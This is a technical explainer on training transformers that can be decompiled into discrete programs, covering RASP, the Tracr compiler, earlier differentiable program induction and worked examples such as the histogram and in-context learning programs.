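# Transformers trained to be decompiled into discrete programs

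## Transformers, the RASP language and the idea of turning a network back into code

A Transformer Program is a neural network whose parts are restricted so that, after training, a fixed procedure can decompile it, which means rewriting its weights as source code, in this case Python. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced the name and the method. The code computes the same function as the network, so a programmer can step through it with an ordinary debugger to see how it produced a particular answer.

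Ordinary training produces matrices of numbers, not a readable program. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure those numbers carry out. The networks that can be converted to code are small, and most experiments with them use puzzles such as sorting eight symbols or counting letters, though a few use news text.

### One short input through a transformer

If the task is to replace each letter in a string with the number of times it occurs, the correct output for "abbc" is 1, 2, 2, 1. The four letters are the tokens, the units in which a transformer receives its input, and their positions are numbered 0 to 3. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of, say, 128 numbers) and adds another vector that depends only on the position. The two b's therefore start with similar but not identical vectors.

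These four vectors are the initial state of the residual stream, the running state at each position that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer never replaces the state. It reads the vector $x$ through one matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another matrix:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + f(x W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

Attention, one of the two kinds of component that do the computing, moves information between positions. Each attention head uses matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector from the state at every position. It scores each pair of positions $i$ and $j$ by taking the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$. For each $i$, the softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head's output at position $i$ is the average of all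 the values using these weights, and an output matrix writes it into the residual stream.

Suppose that, at the first b in "abbc", a head scores the four letters 0, 4, 4 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.01, so the head's output at that position is very nearly the plain average of the values at the two b's. In a language model, a mask would hide the later letters because the model has to predict them, but transformers for counting and sorting usually attend in both directions.

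The other component is the feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (commonly one that sets negative entries to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, a linear classifier gives each possible output a score. A network that has learned to count will give "2" the highest score at the first b.

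### Why trained weights do not read as code

Anyone could write out all these matrix multiplications as a Python script. The script would be exact but nearly useless, because its variables would not correspond to anything a reader could name.

One reason is superposition: a network can represent many more features than its vectors have dimensions, by letting the features share directions. Three features in a plane show the effect. Place their directions 120 degrees apart, and a component that reads along one of them picks up 1 when that feature is present, but also −0.5 when either of the others is. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a geometric bound on this interference. Among $\nu$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, with $\nu \ge m$, some pair must overlap by at least

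$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}}$$

which comes to exactly one half for three vectors in a plane. Large language models have to fit more than fifty thousand tokens, to say nothing of more abstract concepts, into at most a few thousand dimensions. The four families of open models that Liu and colleagues examined all show strong superposition.

The other reason is that heads interfere with each other. Several may write to the same part of the residual stream, and some undo what others wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) reports that in a small four-layer language model, six of the eight heads in one layer write in the direction opposite to an earlier head and together remove about 90% of its output. A head is also not a natural unit of computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter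 model into small pieces with interpretable roles. In the attention layers, those pieces typically spanned several heads, so a translator that worked head by head would split them up.

### RASP

Most of this work builds on RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They wanted to give transformers an abstract counterpart, which they lacked. Recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, already had a natural one in finite-state machines.

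A RASP computation on an input of length $n$ uses only sequences of length $n$ and matrices of size $n \times n$. It starts from two sequences, `tokens` and `indices`; for "abbc" these are [a, b, b, c] and [0, 1, 2, 3]. It computes all other sequences and matrices from these two, using three kinds of operation.

*Element-wise operations* compute a new value at each position from the values already there. `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3, 4].

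*Select* takes a sequence of keys $k$, a sequence of queries $q$ and a predicate $p$, meaning a rule that returns true or false for a pair of values. It produces a selection matrix with one row per query position and one column per key position:

$$S_{ij} = p(k_j, q_i)$$

*Aggregate* takes a selection matrix and a sequence of values $v$, and averages, in each row, the values in the selected columns:

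$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j S_{ij}\,v_j}{\sum_j S_{ij}}$$

If a row selects nothing, aggregate returns a default value such as 0. If it selects exactly one position, aggregate copies the value there, which is how RASP moves tokens between positions. To reverse a string, for example, each position selects the position equally far from the other end and copies its token, so "abbc" becomes "cbba".

| Part of the transformer | Counterpart in RASP |
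|---|---|
| Input vectors for tokens and positions | `tokens`, `indices` |
| Attention weights (query against key) | `select` |
| Weighted average of the values | `aggregate` |
| Feed-forward layer | element-wise operations |
| Contents of the residual stream | the sequences computed so far |

The language also has the same limits as the transformer. A program can read from other positions only through select and aggregate, each choice to select depends on a single pair of positions, and the number of steps in a loop cannot depend on the input.

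### The histogram program, step by step

Counting letters, which the literature calls the histogram task, takes two lines in RASP. The program selects, for each letter, all positions with the same letter, and then counts how many it has selected:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same)
```

On "abbc" the selection matrix `same` looks like this, with a row for each query and a column for each key:

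| | a | b | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row sums are 1, 2, 2, 1, which is the answer. The function `selector_width` returns these sums, but they are hard to compute because aggregate and attention both take averages, and you can't tell from an average how many values went into it. If every position has the value 1, the average is 1 whether it is taken over one position or two.

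Weiss and colleagues work around this by adding a marker, written § here, at the start of the sequence. Every row selects the marker as well as its matching letters. The values to average are 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere, so a row that selects $w$ letters yields $1/(w+1)$, and an element-wise step recovers $w$.

| | § | a | b | b | c | Average $x$ | $1/x - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
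| **a** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
| **b** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
| **c** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The whole program therefore needs one attention head followed by one feed-forward layer. Without the marker it needs a second head.

Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on sequences of up to 100 letters to test whether such counts also apply to networks that learn the task by themselves. With the marker, a network with one layer and one head reached 100% test accuracy, and its attention pattern matched the one in the program. Without the marker, networks with two heads averaged 99.9%, while those with one head reached only 91.9%. So for counting, the hand-written program predicts quite well what a trained network needs.

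The RASP program for sorting uses two layers, yet single-layer transformers still averaged 99.0% accuracy. They appear to have learned a different algorithm that counts how often each symbol occurs and builds the sorted string from the counts, which works because the alphabet is limited. So even when a program solves a task correctly, a network trained on that task may not run the same program.

### From program to weights

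Weiss and colleagues worked out how many heads and layers a RASP program requires, but did not work out its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced *Tracr*, a compiler from Google DeepMind that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer.

The compiler first traces the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each intermediate sequence can take, a finite list because the vocabulary and input length are finite. Each select-aggregate pair then becomes an attention head, and each element-wise operation becomes a feed-forward block. For values from a finite set, that block is in effect a lookup table. The compiler assigns the pieces to layers so that nothing runs before its inputs are ready, then writes out the matrices. To make softmax behave like a true-or-false selection, it multiplies the scores by a large constant, 100 by default, so that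 the selected positions share the weight almost equally and the others get almost none.

The compiled network is readable because Tracr gives every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream and keeps them fixed through the entire network, so a reader can name what each coordinate represents. One of the example programs computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for a variable marking whether the current letter is x, and one for the fraction.

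This is wasteful, so Lindner and colleagues tested how few dimensions a network needs. They froze the compiled weights and used gradient descent to train a single matrix that compresses the residual stream. The fraction program still worked with six dimensions. A compressed sorting program also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its internal states no longer matched those of the original. The average cosine similarity between the two networks' layer outputs (1 would mean identical directions) stayed around 0.8. The mismatch came from the variable for each token's target position, which the compiler had stored with a separate coordinate for every possible value and the compressed network stored as a single number.

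That result matters for anyone who hopes to read code out of trained weights. Gradient descent started from a known program, could change only one matrix, and was explicitly penalized for departing from the original layer outputs, but it still departed from them. An ordinary training run has none of these restraints.

### The inverse problem

Tracr's other limitation is that someone must write the program first. Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way, and nobody knows how to write one in RASP. The interesting direction is the reverse, which is to learn the weights from training data and then turn them into code.

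Tracr cannot simply be run in reverse. Every RASP program corresponds to some transformer, but an arbitrary transformer has fractional attention weights and overlapping features that do not obviously match any short RASP program. Friedman and colleagues avoid this problem by training only networks whose heads follow discrete matching rules and whose variables keep separate coordinates, as in Tracr. Within those limits, gradient descent chooses the rules.

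*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) prints part of a program extracted from a network trained on the histogram task. Much like the hand-written version, it contains a `select` over the tokens, but it then uses a variant of aggregate that adds instead of averaging, so the trick with the marker is unnecessary. Its predicate has separate branches for the input values, where a person would write `==` once. One branch pairs the symbol 4 with the symbol 4, but a rule of the same form could pair 4 with 2, so the network has to learn value by value that the task requires equality.

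Researchers now have three ways to produce a transformer and a matching program, and they do not always distinguish between these ways in the literature.

Compiling starts from a program that a person wrote. Its main use is to produce networks whose algorithms are already known, so that researchers can test interpretability methods on them. For example, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used RASP to hard-code six different procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation, then generated 100 variants of each network. They could check their method for telling algorithms apart because they knew which variants used the same algorithm.

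Training for conversion starts from data. The designer fixes the form that the program may take, gradient descent fills in the content, and the trained network is then converted to code. Examples include Transformer Programs, which mostly use categories, and the Discrete Transformer from *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which works with numbers.

Recovery starts from a transformer trained in the usual way, without the aim of turning it into code, and looks for a short program that behaves the same. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) do this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. The word "inverse" can mislead because Zhang and colleagues describe learning a convertible network as the inverse of what Tracr does, while Huang and colleagues use "the inverse problem" for recovery alone.

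This report is about training transformers so that they can be converted into code. Unlike compiling, this approach doesn't require anyone to know the algorithm beforehand. The code can also be an exact translation, which is an advantage over recovering it from a network trained without restrictions, because training only allows networks that the language can express. This restriction is also the most likely source of trouble, because gradient descent has to find a good solution among discrete rules, where small improvements in the weights no longer lead smoothly from one candidate to the next.

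## Learning programs by gradient descent before transformers

Researchers were trying to train networks into programs about a decade before Transformer Programs. Their approach, differentiable program induction, uses gradient descent to learn a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. A program consists of discrete choices, such as which instruction comes next or which variable it reads. Gradient descent cannot adjust these directly because no instruction lies halfway between "add" and "double", so the learner replaces each choice with a weighted mixture of all the options. It runs the mixture, compares the result with the correct output and adjusts the weights. If training goes well, each mixture ends up with nearly all its weight on one option, which leaves an ordinary program.

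### Networks that imitate a computer

Some early systems are built like computers but never produce source code. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) connects a neural network, called the controller, to a memory made up of rows of numbers. The controller reads a weighted average of all the rows, rather than one row at a time as a normal computer does. An attention head averages the values at different positions in much the same way. Each write also changes every row in proportion to its weight.

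Graves and colleagues trained the system to copy sequences of up to 20 random vectors, then tested it on longer ones. At length 120 it made a few small errors and one large one, duplicating a vector and so pushing all the later ones back a step. A standard recurrent network broke down soon after length 20. The result suggests that the system had learned something like a copying algorithm. After watching which memory rows the network used, Graves and colleagues wrote pseudocode for such an algorithm by hand. It writes each input to the next row, goes back to the start, then reads the rows out in order. The network's own procedure remained spread over the controller's weights, of which the smaller version had about 17,000.

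In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained one recurrent network to run many programs, each stored as a vector. At every step, the network takes in the current program's vector and a view of the workspace, and outputs which program to call next, with what arguments, and whether to stop. One network learned 21 programs for adding numbers, sorting lists and rotating images of cars. After training on lists of up to 20 numbers, it could sort lists of up to about 60, and its addition worked on every length they tried, up to 3,000 digits.

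This needed much richer data than inputs and outputs. Reed and de Freitas supplied execution traces, which record every call that the correct program makes on a given input. Someone generally has to know the algorithm already to produce these traces, so the method is better at teaching a known program than at finding an unknown one. A follow-up, *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019), replaces the traces with tests of whether each program has finished correctly. Its programs are still vectors that only the network can interpret, as are the learned program tokens in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), which a recurrent network executes one at a time.

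### A differentiable interpreter, step by step

To get source code, we have to train the program itself. The interpreter, which executes the program's instructions, can stay fixed. In *TerpreT*, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) designed a language for describing such interpreters. A tiny machine can show how their gradient-descent method works.

The machine has one register, a storage cell that holds a whole number from 0 to 9. Its program has two lines, each either INC, which adds 1, or DBL, which doubles the number. The only training example has input 2 and output 6. Only INC followed by DBL fits it, since the other three possible programs give 4, 5 and 8.

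Let $p$ be the weight on INC in the first line and $q$ the weight on DBL in the second. Both start at 0.5. The interpreter runs both instructions on the input and weights the results, so after the first line the register holds a distribution over numbers, with weight 0.5 on 3 and 0.5 on 4. The interpreter then runs both instructions on both values, which gives 4, 5, 6 and 8 with weight 0.25 each.

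The loss is the negative logarithm of the weight on the correct answer, here $-\log(pq)$. Raising either $p$ or $q$ lowers it, so gradient descent raises both:

| $p$ and $q$ | Weight on 4 | Weight on 5 | Weight on 6 | Weight on 8 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Finally, the learner hardens the mixture by keeping only the option with the largest weight in each line, and prints "INC, DBL". If the weights have already reached 0 and 1, hardening does not change the mixture.

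With more than one register, the interpreter also has to approximate. Suppose a register holds 0 or 1 with equal weight, and the program copies it into a second register. The two registers must then hold the same value. But the interpreter stores a separate distribution for each register, which doesn't record that they match, so an instruction that compares them gives a match a weight of only one half. Tracking every combination of register values would be exact, but it would amount to trying all the programs one by one.

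### Circuits, sketches and logical rules

Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural Random-Access Machines*, had already used registers that hold distributions. Their machine has 14 fixed operations, such as reading from memory, adding and comparing, and a neural controller sets how these are wired together at each step. The controller makes this a borderline case, but the wiring it produces can sometimes be read as code. To make the machine discrete, they replaced every softmax in the wiring with a choice of its largest entry. For copying an array, the controller then produced the same circuit at every step after the first. One register moved a pointer along the array, and another held the distance from the source to the destination. They checked by hand that this works for arrays of any length.

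The discrete machine gave exactly the same outputs as the soft one on only six of the ten tasks. It failed on the other four: finding an item in a linked list by its position, finding one by its value, merging two sorted arrays, and following a path down a search tree. The soft machine got at most 1% of the memory cells wrong in training on these tasks, while the discrete one had error rates of 70% or more. So even an almost perfect soft solution may not contain a working program. Kurach and colleagues thought that penalizing non-discrete choices late in training might help.

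In *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter*, Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2016) reduced what training has to find by having the programmer write a sketch of the program in Forth, an established programming language, with slots for the unknown parts. In one sketch of bubble sort, the loops are already written, and the only part left to learn is whether to swap two numbers, given their values. During training, the machine's next state is a weighted mixture of the swapped and unswapped states. The program counter, which marks the line being executed, can also be spread over several lines.

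After training on lists of two or three numbers, this sketch sorted lists of 64 perfectly. Training on lists of four, which ought to be more informative, cut its accuracy at length 64 to 21%. Bošnjak and colleagues attribute this drop to the length of the computation. Sorting four numbers takes the machine through 120 states, and training became unstable when gradients had to pass back through all of them. The slots are also small neural networks, so the result is a program with learned parts.

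*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) applied the idea to if-then rules, in a method called differentiable inductive logic programming. The learner might receive a list of who is whose parent, together with true and false examples of who is whose grandparent. It puts weights on candidate rules, such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y". It deduces conclusions that are true to a degree, and gradient descent shifts the weights toward rules whose conclusions match the examples. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) lists readable rules and tolerance of noisy data among the method's advantages, but notes that most earlier methods searched only among rules that fit restrictive templates. Getting the weights to settle on discrete rules is still a concern, and *ANDRE*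 (2026), another system of this kind, adds terms to the loss for that purpose.

### Gradient descent against constraint solvers

Like gradient descent, a constraint solver can find a program that fits some examples. It treats the program's choices as unknowns in a set of logical conditions and searches for values that satisfy them all, ruling out many candidates at once. Since a TerpreT description does not depend on the search method, Gaunt and colleagues could give the same problems and examples to gradient descent, the general-purpose solver Z3, the program-synthesis system Sketch, and an integer-programming solver.

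They set twelve tasks on four kinds of machine, with 5 to 16 examples per task. Each alternative had one run, limited to four hours. Gradient descent had up to 120 randomly chosen combinations of training settings, with 20 random starts for each. The table shows the share of starts that reached a correct program, both under the best settings and averaged over all settings, and the time the two constraint solvers took. A dash means the solver ran out of time.

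| Task | Possible programs | Gradient descent, best settings | Gradient descent, average | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Turing machine** | | | | | |
| Invert all bits | 10⁴ | 100% | 51% | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Put a zero in front | 10⁹ | 100% | 37% | 0.9 s | 2.6 s |
| Subtract 1 in binary | 10⁹ | 25% | 2% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| **Logic circuit** | | | | | |
| Swap two bits if a third is set | 10¹⁰ | 0% | 0% | 0.7 s | 2.7 s |
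| Add two bits and a carry | 10¹³ | 0% | 0% | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Add two 2-bit numbers | 10²² | 0% | 0% | 174 s | 355 s |
| **Blocks with jumps** | | | | | |
| Fetch an array element | 10¹⁴ | 50% | 1.1% | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |
| Subtract 1 from each element | 10¹⁹ | 5% | 0.04% | – | 559 s |
| Fetch a linked-list element | 10³³ | 0% | 0% | – | 5,493 s |
| **Assembly code** | | | | | |
| Fetch an array element | 10¹³ | 90% | 16% | 10.5 s | 3.8 s |
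| Subtract 1 from each element | 10²⁰ | 0% | 0% | – | 69 s |
| Fetch a linked-list element | 10²⁹ | 0% | 0% | – | 17 s |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks, Z3 and the integer-programming solver eight each, and gradient descent six. Gradient descent's failure on the circuits is the most striking, because they are short and have no loops. Gaunt and colleagues trained five times as long on the circuit that adds two bits and a carry, but only 3 of 2,400 runs succeeded, while Z3 solved it in two seconds.

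This setting suits solvers because there are only a few clean examples and a short program must fit all of them. Gaunt and colleagues still saw a use for gradient descent where the data are richer, or where the program is one part of a larger network. None of the four methods found a program in 40 hours for the hardest task, merging two sorted lists, which takes 69 steps.

The choice of programming language also matters. The last two machines in the table can express the same programs, but assembly code runs line by line unless it reaches a jump, while every basic block ends in a branch. This difference cut Sketch's time on the linked list from an hour and a half with basic blocks to 17 seconds with assembly. *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters* (Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) found a similar effect for gradient descent. It reported that differentiable interpreters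 had so far solved only very simple problems, and that features from functional programming, such as built-in loops and data that cannot be changed once written, made much more complex programs learnable.

### Why gradient descent gets stuck

Gaunt and colleagues constructed a problem that is trivial for the solvers but very hard for gradient descent. It has $K$ variables in a ring, each 0 or 1. The first is known to be 0, and every variable must equal its neighbours, so the only answer is all zeros.

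Suppose that during training one stretch of the ring has settled on 0 and the next on 1, with a single undecided variable between them. If $\mu$ is the weight it puts on 1, the two conditions it is part of contribute

$$-\log(1-\mu) - \log \mu$$

to the loss. This is lowest at $\mu = 0.5$, so the variable stays undecided. Its neighbours do not move either, because the gradient through a softmax vanishes once the weight has reached 0 or 1. Rounding does not help: whichever way the undecided variable goes, it will disagree with one neighbour. The number of such dead ends grows exponentially with the length of the ring, to at least $2^{(K-1)/2}$. Random starts do run into them:

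| Length of the ring | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of 100 tuned settings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |

The tuned settings include random noise in the gradients, which can help a run escape a dead end. Kurach and colleagues also relied on noise. With their best settings, about 11% of random starts reached zero error, compared with about 1% without noise. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) reports a similar tenfold gain on the same type of machine. The method is still fragile, since about nine in ten runs fail even with noise and careful tuning.

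Spare capacity also helped gradient descent. Gaunt and colleagues used it to build a NAND gate (which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1) from simpler gates. With the minimum of two gates and two wires, 36% of starts succeeded, and with three of each, 60% did. The bit-adding circuit also became easier to learn with extra wires and gates, whereas extra parts generally slow a solver down. The resulting program contains useless instructions, which someone then has to remove.

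Neural Random-Access Machines reached low error on linked lists and merging, where TerpreT's gradient descent found nothing. Gaunt and colleagues suspected that the neural controller and the many operations running in parallel make the search easier. The low error seems to contradict the comparison with solvers, but the discrete version of Kurach's machine failed on both tasks, among others. Neither project got a working discrete program for them from gradient descent.

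### What changes with a transformer

Earlier papers had already described all these difficulties when Friedman and colleagues began training Transformer Programs in 2023. They still relaxed discrete choices and hardened them afterwards, but they used random, nearly discrete samples (the Gumbel-Softmax method), whereas TerpreT passes whole distributions forward. The larger change is in the machine that runs the program.

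A transformer has no program counter, loops or jumps. It applies a fixed number of layers to all positions at once, and Friedman and colleagues use at most three layers for their algorithmic tasks. Gradients therefore pass through a few layers instead of 120 machine states, and there is no uncertainty about which line is running. Training only has to determine which variables each head reads and which values its predicate matches.

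That is still a very large space. In a sorting task with eight possible values per variable, a first-layer attention head reads its key, query and value each from one of two variables, and its predicate pairs each of the eight query values with one of eight key values. This gives $2^3 \times 8^8$, or about 130 million, possible settings for a single head. The best sorting network has twelve such heads, which gives more than $10^{97}$ combinations before counting its other components. That network reached 99.8% accuracy, whereas no method solved TerpreT's merging task, which had about $10^{103}$ possible programs.

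One likely reason is that a Transformer Program can be partly right. TerpreT searches for a program that fits every example, and a single wrong instruction usually makes the whole program fail. A Transformer Program ends with an ordinary linear classifier that adds up evidence from all the variables, so a rule can be useful without being part of a complete algorithm. In one learned sorting program, a head looks for a 1 from early positions in the output, and finding one only makes the answer "1" more likely at those positions. Spare heads probably help too, as spare gates did in TerpreT. The resulting program may be accurate but resemble a collection of hints more than an algorithm such as bubble sort.

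Giving up loops also limits the length of input a program can handle. The Forth sketch, trained on lists of three, could sort lists of 64 because its loop could run for as long as necessary. A Transformer Program's predicates list the positions one by one, up to a maximum length fixed before training, so a program trained for eight positions has no rule for a ninth.

The old search problem also remained. Friedman and colleagues say they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for many of the tasks on which training falls short, and conclude that the main obstacle is optimization.

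## Named variables and discrete rules: the constraints that make a transformer a program

The two restrictions on a Transformer Program, named variables and discrete rules, are easiest to follow in the smallest example that Friedman and colleagues trained. It has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward layers, and it solves a toy form of in-context learning, in which the model uses a pattern in the input rather than one memorized during training. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the answer is the number that followed that letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1, because a 1 came after the first a. If the final letter hasn't appeared before, the answer is a special "unknown" symbol.

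### Reading and writing variables

This network's residual stream starts with two categorical variables, `tokens` and `positions`. Each has cardinality $k = 10$, because there are ten tokens (four letters, four numbers, a start token and a padding token) and the longest input has ten positions. The network represents each value as a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the residual stream starts with 20 coordinates at every position.

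An ordinary attention head reads the residual stream through matrices that can mix all the coordinates. In a Transformer Program, each of these matrices has to copy one variable and ignore the rest. If the stream holds $m$ variables, a gate $\pi$ with $m$ entries has a 1 for the variable to read and zeros elsewhere. The reading matrix is then a stack of $k \times k$ identity matrices, all but one of them multiplied by zero:

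$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \pi_1 I_k \\ \vdots \\ \pi_m I_k \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \pi_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{m} \pi_i = 1$$

Every head has three gates, one each for the query, key and value. In the first layer of the example, a gate of (1, 0) reads `tokens` and a gate of (0, 1) reads `positions`.

Heads write by concatenation. If $h(x)$ is the output of a head, the new state is

$$x_{\text{new}} = [\,x\,;\,h(x)\,]$$

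This is equivalent to the usual addition if both parts are first padded with zeros, so the network still has a residual stream in the ordinary sense. Each categorical head adds one variable with $k$ coordinates, so an attention-only network with $L$ layers of $H$ heads ends up with a width of $(2 + LH)k$, which is 40 in the example. The best sorting network also has numerical heads, which add one coordinate each, and feed-forward layers, which add $k$. Counted the same way, its stream ends up with 39 variables in 221 coordinates.

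Exactly one component produces each variable, and no other component can overwrite or cancel it later. In ordinary transformers, heads sometimes do overwrite or cancel what other components have written. The drawback is that the stream grows with every head, so gates in later layers have more variables to select from.

The gates also make it easy to see which variables a network uses. Friedman and colleagues counted the variables that heads read in programs for the RASP tasks. In the first layer, 79% of categorical heads used `positions` as the query, 83% used it as the key, and 83% copied `tokens`. Much of the early work therefore consists of fetching tokens from particular positions. By the third layer, 58% copied the output of an earlier head.

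### The matching rule in an attention head

Once a head has its query and key variables, it needs a predicate. This is a $k \times k$ matrix of zeros and ones, with a row for each query value and a column for each key value. Every row contains exactly one 1, which marks the key value that matches. The scores for all pairs of positions are

$$S = (xW_Q)\, W_{\text{predicate}}\, (xW_K)^{\top}$$

The query at position $i$ is one-hot, so multiplying it by the predicate matrix picks out one row. Multiplying that row by the one-hot key at position $j$ picks out one entry, so $S_{ij}$ is 1 if the rule pairs the two values and 0 otherwise. This operation is RASP's `select` with a learned predicate.

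The rule constrains only rows, so several query values can match the same key value. This makes it looser than the one-to-one mapping between query and key values that Friedman and colleagues describe.

The head then has to choose one position to read from. If it averaged two tokens, the result would be half of one and half of the other, which is not a value of any categorical variable. It therefore uses hard attention, giving all the weight to the position with the highest score:

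$$A_i = \text{one-hot}\big(\arg\max_j S_{ij}\big)$$

In an ordinary transformer, two attention scores are rarely equal. In a transformer trained to be decompiled into a discrete program, every score is 0 or 1, so the design needs a rule for rows with no match and for rows with several matches.

If nothing matches, the head reads the first position, which holds the start token. To get this effect, the network adds a term to the first score in each row:

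$$\bar S_{i1} = S_{i1} + \big(1 - \max_j S_{ij}\big)$$

The term in brackets is 1 when the whole row is zero, and 0 otherwise.

If several positions match, the head reads the nearest. The network multiplies each score by a factor that falls from 1 at a distance of one to $1/N$ at a distance of $N$, where $N$ is the length of the sequence. The factor for the head's own position is also $1/N$, so the head reads its own position only if nothing else matches. If attention is bidirectional, two matches equally far to the left and right still tie, and the implementation needs a convention for choosing between them.

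When a head that copies tokens finds no match, its output is therefore clear, because the start token cannot be confused with a letter or a number. The output is less clear when the head copies another variable, because it returns that variable's value at the first position, which may also occur elsewhere.

### The in-context learning program by hand

With the start token at position 0, the string "a1b2b2a" occupies positions 1 to 7. This network uses a causal mask, so each position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

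In training, the first head learned to use `positions` for both its query and its key, and `tokens` as its value. Its predicate is:

| Query position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching key position** | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

Each position from 1 to 8 attends to the one before it, so the head copies the previous token. Position 0 has nothing before it. Its rule points to position 7, which the mask hides, so the head defaults to the start token.

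The entry for position 9 looks like a mistake, since it should be 8. It makes the head write the start token there instead of a number. But position 9 is the last one in the longest sequences and always holds a letter, and the second head matches letters only with letters. Neither value could affect the answer, so correcting the entry would not have reduced the training loss.

The second head uses `tokens` as both its query and its value, and the first head's output as its key. Its predicate pairs each letter with itself. It pairs the six other tokens with the padding token, which does not occur in this input, so they match nothing. A letter therefore matches the positions directly after an earlier copy of itself.

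| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token** | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| **First head's output** | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| **Match for second head** | none | none | none | none | none | 4 | none | 2 |
| **Second head's output** | start | start | start | start | start | 2 | start | 1 |

At position 7 the query is a. The first head outputs an a only at position 2. The token there is 1, so the second head writes 1, which is correct. For the second b, at position 5, the second head matches position 4 and writes 2. The letters at positions 1 and 3 are new, so the second head writes the start token, which the final classifier has to translate into "unknown". The task requires no predictions at the numbers.

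If the string ended in b instead, positions 4 and 6 would both match, and the head would read position 6 because it is closer. Either position would give the same result, since each letter keeps the same number throughout a sequence.

Interpretability researchers already knew this two-step pattern from ordinary transformers, where they call the second head an induction head. They had to infer the two steps from attention patterns and weights, whereas in this program the steps follow directly from six gates and two small tables. The program made no errors on the test data.

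### Counts

Hard attention cannot count, because it reads a single position however many match. Friedman and colleagues therefore add a second kind of head for numerical variables. The residual stream gets an extra coordinate called `ones`, which is 1 at every position. A numerical head computes its scores $S$ from a query, a key and a predicate as before, but then adds up the values at all the matching positions:

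$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j S_{ij}\,\text{var}_j$$

If the value is `ones`, the result is the number of matches. A numerical head in a later layer can also add up counts from earlier layers.

A standard transformer would also need a feed-forward layer, as in the marker trick. Building the operation in makes counting much easier to learn. Accuracy on the histogram task fell from 100% to 83% when the model had only categorical heads and categorical feed-forward layers.

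All numerical variables are whole numbers in a known range. For inputs of up to eight tokens, a head that sums `ones` returns a number from 0 to 8, and a head that sums such counts returns at most 64. These limits make it possible to list every input a feed-forward layer could receive, which is necessary for converting the layer to code.

### Lookup tables

A feed-forward layer in a Transformer Program reads two variables, either both categorical or both numerical, and writes one categorical variable. Gates pick the inputs. In between sits an ordinary small neural network with one hidden layer, followed by a step that keeps only the largest output:

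$$z = \text{one-hot}\big(\arg\max f(xW_{\text{in}})\big)$$

The weights inside $f$ can be anything. Two categorical inputs have only $k^2$ combinations, so one can run $f$ on all of them and record the results in a table that replaces $f$. With $k = 16$, the table has 256 entries and describes the layer completely.

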